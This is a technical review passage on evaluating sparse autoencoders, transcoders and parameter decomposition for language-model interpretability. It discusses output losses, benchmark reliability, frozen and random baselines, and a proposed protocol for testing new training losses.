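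Training on the network's output can also miss rare features. A network might have a feature for deception that affects its behaviour only in situations missing from the SAE's training text. Leaving that feature out would not increase the KL divergence during training, even though someone monitoring the network for deception would need it.

Even when a latent matters, its effect may differ between contexts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed individual latents of Gemma-2-2B across many texts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few latents had a consistent effect. Latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, tended to vary in their effects along several directions. Latents tied to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, had more scattered effects, presumably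 because the word to copy kept changing. Such a latent can be essential to a computation without promoting any particular token, so the steering test for gradient SAEs would probably rate it as useless.

The network's weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on the training text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use them to calculate which tokens a latent promotes and how it changes what the next layer's attention heads attend to. They checked the first calculation by switching latents off. In 88–100% of pairs, switching off a latent that promotes a coherent set of tokens changed the score of its most closely associated token more than switching off a comparable latent did. The latents were most involved in attention in the middle layers. The weights can therefore indicate how a network would use a direction, but not whether the SAE learned the right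 one.

### Learning the step from input to output

A transcoder is trained to predict a layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE is trained to reconstruct an activation from itself. This makes the transcoder's training target closer to the network's computation.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared an SAE with a transcoder on a language model whose correct features they knew. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. Each active neuron adds a known vector to the layer's output, and these neurons were much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. The SAE and the transcoder each had 8,192 latents, with eight active at a time, and were trained to reproduce the output of the same layer. The only difference was that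 the SAE received that output, while the transcoder received the layer's input.

The transcoder's error was 0.010, and the SAE's was 0.038. The average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with two other TopK rules.

Both methods minimised squared error against the same target, so the loss formula can't explain the difference. The layer's input contains information about which neurons will fire, and this information is hard to work out from their combined output. The test favours transcoders because this layer, unlike an ordinary one, has exactly the same form as a TopK transcoder, and the true weights would give zero error. Even with this advantage, transcoders reached a cosine of 0.709, which is far from full recovery.

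More recent methods combine transcoders with output losses. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) describes a loss with three parts: the KL divergence, the squared error of the activations at each layer, and a bridging loss. The bridging loss runs the original model's activations at one layer through the remaining layers of the sparse version and compares the predictions. It also runs the sparse version's activations through the remaining layers of the original. This makes it harder to reach a low loss by other routes, because each half of the sparse model has to work with the other half of the original.

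*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains transcoders backward from the last layer. The last transcoder learns to match the model's predictions, and each earlier one then learns to predict the active features of the one after it, so an early feature is valuable only if it helps predict later ones. One risk is that a wrong feature in the last layer becomes part of the target for all the layers before it.

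### Removing parts in every combination

Parameter decomposition applies output losses to the network's weights instead of its activations. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces and tries to find the few that the network needs on each input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) trains small neural networks to predict each piece's importance on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then partly removes unimportant pieces at random and penalises any change in the output. A separate penalty favours low importance, since otherwise every piece could score 1.

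Removing pieces at random makes this a stricter test than end-to-end SAE training, which checks the output only with all inactive latents off. Suppose a weight matrix $W$ is split into three pieces, $W$, $U$ and $-U$. Removing $U$ and $-U$ together leaves the network unchanged, so both look unnecessary. Removing only $U$ leaves $W - U$, which may behave very differently. A test that removes pieces in different combinations would expose this arbitrary split.

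*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) replaces the random removals with ones chosen to do as much damage as possible. Any set of pieces that includes the important ones must reproduce the output. This addresses the problem of other routes more directly than matching the output once, because an explanation that works only when certain pieces happen to cancel will fail. The method also has an advantage over activation-based methods because its pieces must add up to the network's actual weights.

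On a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, the method gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy than transcoders trained in the standard way. It was more robust than transcoders trained end to end when parts of the network were replaced differently in evaluation than in training. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder latents and showed less feature splitting.

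The tests still use a particular set of texts, so a piece that matters only in unusual situations could look unnecessary. Bushnaq and colleagues also note that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms assumes that such mechanisms exist outside toy models. Their best evidence apart from these tests comes from an edit in which they used their understanding of the pieces to rewrite by hand part of how the model predicts emotions. The model's behaviour changed as they intended. This is only a proof of concept in a small model, but predicting the result of a change to the weights is harder than matching the output of an unchanged network.

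## Whether existing tests can show that a corrected loss is better

Few researchers test an SAE by editing a network's weights and predicting the result. Papers that propose a new loss usually report standard scores instead, many from the *SAEBench* collection (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025).

### What the usual tests measure

Explained variance measures only reconstruction, and one high-variance direction can inflate it. Automated interpretability scores how well a language model can use a short description of a latent to predict when that latent fires.

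Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, such as French text or a positive review. The tester picks the $k$ latents whose average values differ most between texts with and without the concept, then fits a linear classifier to those latents alone.

The causal editing test, RAVEL, uses facts about entities. To edit "Paris is in France", the tester copies selected latent values from the code for "Tokyo" into the code for "Paris" and puts the decoded activation back into the model. After a successful edit, the model outputs Japan as the country Paris is in but still outputs French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit with no effect would score about 0.5.

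The table matches these tests, and agreement between random seeds, to the meanings of faithful.

| Test | Part of the SAE it uses | Meaning of faithful it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | Encoder and decoder | None directly |
| Automated interpretability | Encoder | None directly |
| Sparse probing | Encoder | Linear readouts |
| Causal editing | Encoder and decoder | Functional importance |
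| Seed agreement | Usually the decoder | Reproducibility |

None of these tests measures feature recovery, because nobody has a list of a language model's true features.

### Recovery when the features are known

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features, giving each SAE one latent per feature and an L0 equal to the true average of 20 active features. Even when all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only three of them with a cosine similarity above 0.8, whereas TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK and the two other designs that failed to recover the features still explained about 67% of the variance.

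When feature frequencies ranged from about 6% of samples to about one in 300,000, all four designs explained about the same share of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Designs can therefore explain the same share of the variance and still differ greatly in how many features they recover.

These results don't show that squared error is the wrong loss. TopK and BatchTopK both minimise it, and BatchTopK should have had an advantage because the number of active features varied between samples. The difference between their results could come from the optimiser, or from wrong dictionaries that reconstruct better when the number of active latents can vary. Computing the loss of an SAE built from the true features would help distinguish between these explanations.

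*SynthSAEBench* is a more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. Many features form hierarchies, and others tend to occur together. The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents, since real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than there are features. One score pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages their cosine similarities. An F1 score measures whether latents fire when their features do.

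The benchmark includes a design with a corrected loss, the Matryoshka SAE. It adds up the reconstruction errors from nested groups of latents:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. This can discourage absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent belongs to the smallest group and the "short" latent doesn't. On the word "short", the smallest group has a squared error of 1 if the general latent fires and 2 if it stays off. The full dictionary reconstructs the word perfectly either way, so only the extra term favours the true dictionary.

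In the benchmark's experiments, Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best, with a peak F1 score of about 0.88, despite poor explained variance. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best explained variance but poor recovery. Someone who ranked these SAEs by reconstruction would have rejected the better loss. Supervised classifiers trained on the same activations reached an F1 score of 0.97, so even the Matryoshka SAEs had room for improvement.

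However, Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active latents, the average best cosine similarity was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka, the lowest of the four designs. Their training settings and recovery score differed from the benchmark's, so a new loss needs testing under more than one setup.

The synthetic features are also constructed as linear directions, and nobody knows how closely their hierarchies and frequencies resemble those of features in a language model. Good results on such data are therefore weaker evidence for a loss than poor results are against it.

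### Autoencoders with frozen parts

The partly random baselines that Korznikov and colleagues trained on real models differ in what training can still adjust:

- **Frozen decoder:** the directions stay random, and training adjusts only when and how strongly the latents fire.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, but training adjusts the firing thresholds and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, and the encoder learns freely.

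The best baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on probing with one latent. They also scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAEs, and 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing these tests doesn't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

The headline numbers come from different baselines, though. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with about 160 active latents.

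| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched the trained SAE on every test. The frozen decoder's random directions had the same covariance as real activations, which gave it some advantage. Across 30 comparisons with three seeds each, the trained SAEs were significantly better on explained variance in all 30, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51–0.53 on editing, close to the score for an edit with no effect, so that test could show little difference between them and the baselines.

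A partly frozen SAE still learns with its other part. Probing and automated interpretability use only the code, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn what they measure. As a check, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports one control that shuffled the decoder directions of a published Gemma SAE among its latents, and another that replaced all the weights with random ones while keeping L0 about the same.

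| SAE | Probing, five latents | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder made almost no difference to probing or interpretability, so these scores are not evidence that an SAE's directions are right. But the fully random SAE did clearly worse, which suggests that training teaches the encoder something useful. The small gap between frozen and trained SAEs also looks larger when compared with the gap for a random SAE. On probing with five latents, Korznikov and colleagues' best baseline was 0.05 below the trained SAE, while Chanin's random SAE was only 0.11 below the original.

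The soft-frozen decoder needs a separate explanation, because it did well on editing, which does use the directions. A latent with a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of closely matching an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment may be enough for an edit to work.

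Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the editing score only from 0.728 to 0.681. Even at 0.95, a latent can have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature. The baselines therefore show that a good score doesn't imply accurate directions, but they don't show that SAEs learn nothing.

Korznikov and colleagues also found that frozen TopK SAEs scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma, and they suggest that TopK succeeded on synthetic data only because that data was simplified. This doesn't follow, because if the tests can't detect feature recovery, similar scores are no evidence that recovery failed on Gemma.

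### How much of a score is noise

Chanin also measured how much scores change when the same SAE goes through the same test with a different random seed. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a score and each SAE has $S$ independent runs, a difference between two SAEs is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds

$$t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}.$$

The multiplier of $s$ is about 2.27 for three runs. For a single run the formula has no degrees of freedom, so Chanin uses the spread from five repeated evaluations of one SAE. This gives a multiplier of 3.93. The table applies both multipliers to a Gemma SAE with 65,000 latents.

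| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference, one run | Three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| Probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 | 0.048 |

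The last two tests switch latents off. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading association, such as between being a doctor and being male. SCR measures how much of this bias disappears when the tester switches off the latents most associated with gender. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) switches off latents tied to one class, such as a profession, and compares the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to other classes' classifiers.

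SCR and TPP have problems beyond noise. On synthetic data, SCR ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, even at its standard setting of ten latents. When it switched off 500 latents, SAEs with better feature recovery tended to score worse. TPP had almost no correlation with recovery at ten latents, and both scores fell during training when the tests switched off 500. Chanin recommends against using either. Probing tracked recovery better, with correlations of up to 0.87, but its scores can saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' average cosine similarity with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

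The thresholds in the table cover only randomness in the test, and training adds more. In Korznikov and colleagues' table, the fully trained SAE's score on one-latent probing had a standard deviation of 0.026 across three seeds. With three runs of each SAE, a difference would have to exceed about 0.06 to be reliable, which is twice the gap between the trained SAE and the best frozen one. For an observed gap of 0.03 to be reliable, each SAE would need about eight runs.

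Small design changes are especially hard to judge. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the versions. Four of those measured reconstruction. On several tests, a different version scored best with each seed.

### Measuring the claimed gains

The gaps between frozen and trained SAEs roughly indicate how much a better loss would have to improve scores. Weighted SAEs gained an average of 3.8 points on interpretability, slightly more than the three points between the best frozen baseline and the fully trained SAE. Either the weights had a remarkably large effect, or something other than better directions raised the score. The comparison is approximate because the models and scoring procedures differ. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* reports that choices in the interpretability pipeline together cause more variation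 in scores than the choice of SAE architecture.

Whitening raised one-latent probing scores by about 0.055 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. This gain is probably real, because it is an average over many configurations and exceeds both the frozen gap of 0.03 and Chanin's single-run threshold of 0.035. But probing uses only the encoder, so the gain is evidence of more concentrated readouts rather than better directions. The loss that preserves linear readouts lowered five-latent probing scores by only 0.004 in a single pair of SAEs. We can't tell from one pair whether the loss makes probing worse, because repeating the probe with new seeds doesn't capture variation between training runs.

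Chanin's findings also weaken some of the earlier evidence. Whitening greatly improved ReLU SAEs' scores on SCR and TPP, which switch latents off, and SCR contributed to the mixed results for KL fine-tuning. Neither result is now a good reason to accept or reject the change it concerns.

### Reconstruction converges first

A loss can also look better or worse than it is because training stopped too early. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer that had learned modular arithmetic. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, but agreement between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and eventually reached 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

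That random value is about 0.30 rather than zero because the score compares each direction with its closest match in the other dictionary, and even random dictionaries contain some fairly similar directions. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* therefore compares every agreement score with a random baseline. In short training runs, reconstruction seemed to have converged while agreement was still within 1.5% of that baseline. Longer training raised agreement between directions, but agreement between codes lagged behind.

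More data has a similar effect in language models. Ghosh and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. By 25 million tokens, the SAEs preserved Gemma's predictions nearly as well as the reference. But the share of features that closely matched the reference was only 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million. Probing scores barely depended on the amount of data, and SAEs trained on less data sometimes scored higher.

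Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction. Better agreement need not mean worse reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built SAEs from features that recurred across several runs, higher explained variance accompanied more reproducible features. Still, a loss that merely speeds up convergence could make features look more reproducible at a fixed training budget, so a comparison needs results from several points in training.

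### Interpretable latents with hidden faults

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared each SAE's interpretability with how well its latents steered the model. They scored steering by whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Among SAEs with similar L0, the correlation averaged 0.17, with a confidence interval that included zero.

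Wang and colleagues then selected latents that strongly changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering by 53% over the best earlier selection method, but interpretability no longer correlated with steering. A loss that raises interpretability scores may therefore not improve steering.

A latent can also have a clear description and still miss many relevant texts. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each latent. Of 1,347 latents with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new texts do not obviously explain these failures, since human raters judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other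 real examples. Absorption could cause such failures, and an interpretability score based mainly on a latent's own examples could easily miss them.

Average scores can also hide faults in the latents that matter most. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) examined more than 600 SAEs and grouped latents by their average share of the total activation. It tested each latent's description by using it to rank three texts by how strongly the latent fired. The ranking was exactly right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares and 64.1% for the rest, a small difference that appeared in about two thirds of the SAEs. In a typical SAE, these dominant latents also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicate pairs per latent as active latents overall.

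Some of this redundancy comes from what Zhang and Wang call feature sharding, where several latents write similar directions but fire in different contexts. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "their". The first fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together only seven times. Their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.74, and adding either one in unrelated contexts raised the score of the same chosen token, "aim", by about 0.6. The usual metrics would not reveal this overlap, because each latent has a coherent description and the two rarely count toward L0 at the same time. But a cosine similarity of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, so the two latents may not represent exactly the same feature.

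### A protocol for testing a new loss

These results suggest a stricter way to compare a new loss with an existing one:

1. **Begin with known features.** Use one dataset in which features combine freely and another with nested features, and vary their frequencies and strengths. Score both the directions and the codes, since, as *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* points out, a correct dictionary and perfect reconstruction don't guarantee correct codes. Then compute both losses for an SAE built from the true features. If the old loss prefers a wrong SAE and the new loss prefers the true one, the correction addresses objective mismatch. If both losses already prefer the true SAE, any improvement comes from optimisation.

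2. **Match L0 on a real model.** Give both SAEs the same width, training data and average number of active latents. For losses with a sparsity penalty, adjust its weight during training until L0 reaches the target, as the *SynthSAEBench* experiments do. Repeat the comparison at several L0 values, because a budget below the true L0 can reward blended features. Also report how many latents never fire.

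3. **Train several pairs.** Use at least five seeds, with the same starting weights and data order for both losses within each pair. Pairing removes some of the noise from the comparison. Choose the main tests and the smallest gain worth reporting before seeing the results.

4. **Train frozen baselines with both losses.** Suppose the new loss raises interpretability from 75 to 79 for the full SAE and from 72 to 76 for one with a frozen decoder. The gain is four points in both cases, so better directions probably don't explain it. A gain that appears only when the directions can learn is stronger evidence. Include shuffled-decoder and fully random SAEs to find out which tests use the decoder and what score an untrained SAE gets.

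5. **Measure agreement from different starting weights.** Compare runs of the same loss across pairs, not the two members of a pair, because those share a starting point. Report directions and codes separately, subtract the average activation first, and include the score for random dictionaries. Continue training until agreement levels off, or report how it changes over time.

6. **Look beyond the average latent.** Report interpretability separately for the most dominant latents, count near-duplicate directions, and test whether latents fire on new examples of the concepts in their descriptions. For probing, use the version with 113 datasets.

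7. **Finish with a causal test that played no part in training.** Choose latents and predict their effects on one set of texts, then edit or remove them on another set. For comparison, make equally large changes along other latents' directions. If the new loss includes KL divergence, use RAVEL edits instead of the loss gap, or check whether removing a "starts with S" latent impairs spelling on words where the latent is supposed to fire, including "short".
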